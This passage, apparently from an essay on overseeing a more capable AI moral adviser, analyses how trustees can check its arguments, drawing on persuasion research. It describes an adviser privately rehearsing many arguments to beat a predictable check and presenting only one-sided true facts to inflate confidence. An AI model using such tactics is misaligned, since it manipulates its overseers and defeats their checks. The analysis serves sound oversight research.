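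The trustees could limit how many arguments the adviser submits. With three submissions, the chance that a bad one passes is at most about 3%, provided the adviser can't rehearse. An adviser that can predict the panel's verdicts can try 1,000 arguments privately and submit the one that passes. The limit works better if the check includes something unpredictable, such as spot checks chosen after submission. The limit must also cover everyone competing for the trustees' attention. If 1,000 advisers submit one bad argument each and the trustees hear only about the winner, the problem is the same as if one adviser had tried 1,000 times.

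Listeners can also search for an argument that passes the check. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that such systems could intensify motivated reasoning. For example, a trustee who dislikes the grant could keep asking for objections until one passes, and then forget how many failed.

If the trustees fix the question and the premises before the adviser starts, they remove much of this freedom. The adviser can then search only for derivations, and a proof assistant will reject the invalid ones however many it tries. The premises must be consistent, because otherwise the adviser could prove either side.

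A listener who fixes the acceptance rule in advance can benefit from letting the speaker choose what is checked. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives an example in which a request has two qualities, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The listener should accept if they add up to at least 1, but has time to check only one. Checking the first quality and accepting if it is at least 1/2 gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting the speaker choose which quality to show, and accepting if it is at least 2/3, gives the wrong decision only a sixth of the time, and no other rule has a lower error rate. If the speaker chose but the threshold stayed at 1/2, the error rate would still be a quarter, so the improvement depends on setting a higher threshold for evidence that the speaker has selected.

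Publishing the rule also shows dishonest speakers what they have to say. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, the listener announces conditions in advance, and the speaker then gives a description of the facts that must meet those conditions but may be false. The model assumes that agents have limited reasoning ability, and a much more capable speaker may easily exploit a rule that ordinary speakers find hard to exploit.

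If an evaluator scores arguments instead of passing or failing them, a reasoner's search for the best argument can sometimes improve the evaluator's decisions. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares a random observation with the best of a larger batch. If scores vary around their true level in a bell curve, the best of 1,000 varies only about a third as much as a single score, so a real difference in quality is easier to see. The evaluator has to know the size of the batch and raise the standard to match. With some other distributions, taking the best makes the evaluator's decisions worse. Nobody knows how the scores of moral arguments are distributed, or whether the best arguments for true conclusions score higher than the best arguments for false ones.

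If the trustees choose the premises themselves, the adviser can't search for convenient ones, though it can still decide which consequences to mention. But the adviser also can't introduce a moral consideration the trustees have overlooked, which may be the most valuable thing a wiser adviser can offer.

### Three ways to respond

After checking what they can, trustees have to decide what to do about the rest. They can ignore arguments they can't fully check, accept them in proportion to their trust in the adviser, or change their view only as far as the checked parts support.

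Alexander calls the first response epistemic learned helplessness in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He limits it mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but thinks that most people would be wrong to act on every argument they can't refute. Even the cleverest people he knows don't live by the argument that we may be in a computer simulation, although he has never heard a coherent argument against it. A law student commenting on the essay cites *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student found the legal and scientific arguments for sterilisation at the time very convincing. A judge who refused to follow them would have reached the better verdict, as did the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, who gave no reasons.

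The same stubbornness would have kept people supporting sterilisation once that became the ordinary view. Alexander accepts a drawback of this kind, and writes that only people who never learn such helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. Doctors can refuse to believe a clever new theory until enough trials have tested it, but no trial will settle whether step 4 is true.

Trustees who ignore the adviser's arguments could miss many true claims. Suppose they initially give each of 100 moral claims a 20% chance of being true, and the adviser argues for all of them. If the adviser takes the true side 90% of the time, about 69 of the claims are true, and the trustees will act on none of them.

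Trustees who correctly estimate the adviser's reliability and act on all 100 claims will get those 69 right and 31 wrong. But if they believe the adviser is right 90% of the time when it is actually right 50% of the time, they will get about 80 wrong. Forethought's essay gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and predicts that AI will get closer to them than humans even if it falls short. This may be right, but the trustees still need to know how reliable their own adviser is.

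Trust has another drawback if everyone follows the same few advisers. McKenna discusses John Stuart Mill's worry about "dead dogmas", beliefs that people repeat but can't explain. McKenna finds it hard to say how AI would cause this, but agrees that something has gone badly wrong if nobody in a society knows the reasons for and against its views. Such a society would also have trouble noticing when its advisers were wrong.

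Under the third response, the trustee in the example moves from 15% to 36% confidence that the argument for the grant is sound, and stays there unless something other than the adviser's eloquence supports steps 4 and 5. This allows some moral progress, because people's views often rest partly on factual mistakes or inconsistencies, which checks can expose. But the trustee will respond too slowly when the adviser has noticed a true moral premise that nobody can test. An early opponent of slavery could refute false claims about enslaved people, but still needed listeners to accept that those people's interests counted equally.

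Even a cautious listener can be misled by accurate facts. Suppose there are 20 facts in favour of the grant and 20 against, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for its own side, so that they cancel out. If the adviser presents only the first 20 and the trustees treat them as a fair sample, the combined ratio is 1.2<sup>20</sup>, or about 38. Their confidence rises from 50% to 97%, even though they have checked every fact they were given. They therefore need someone to find and check the strongest facts on the other side before they change their minds, as in the opposite-side test.

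The third response seems the best default for an adviser whose moral reliability nobody can measure, but how much confidence the trustees need depends on the decision. If the harm from being wrong would be a tenth of the benefit from being right, as it might be with a small trial of the grant in one town, acting makes sense at any confidence above about 9%. If the harm would equal the benefit, they need more than 50%. The 36% from the checked argument would justify the trial, but would not by itself justify a national policy whose potential harm equals its potential benefit.
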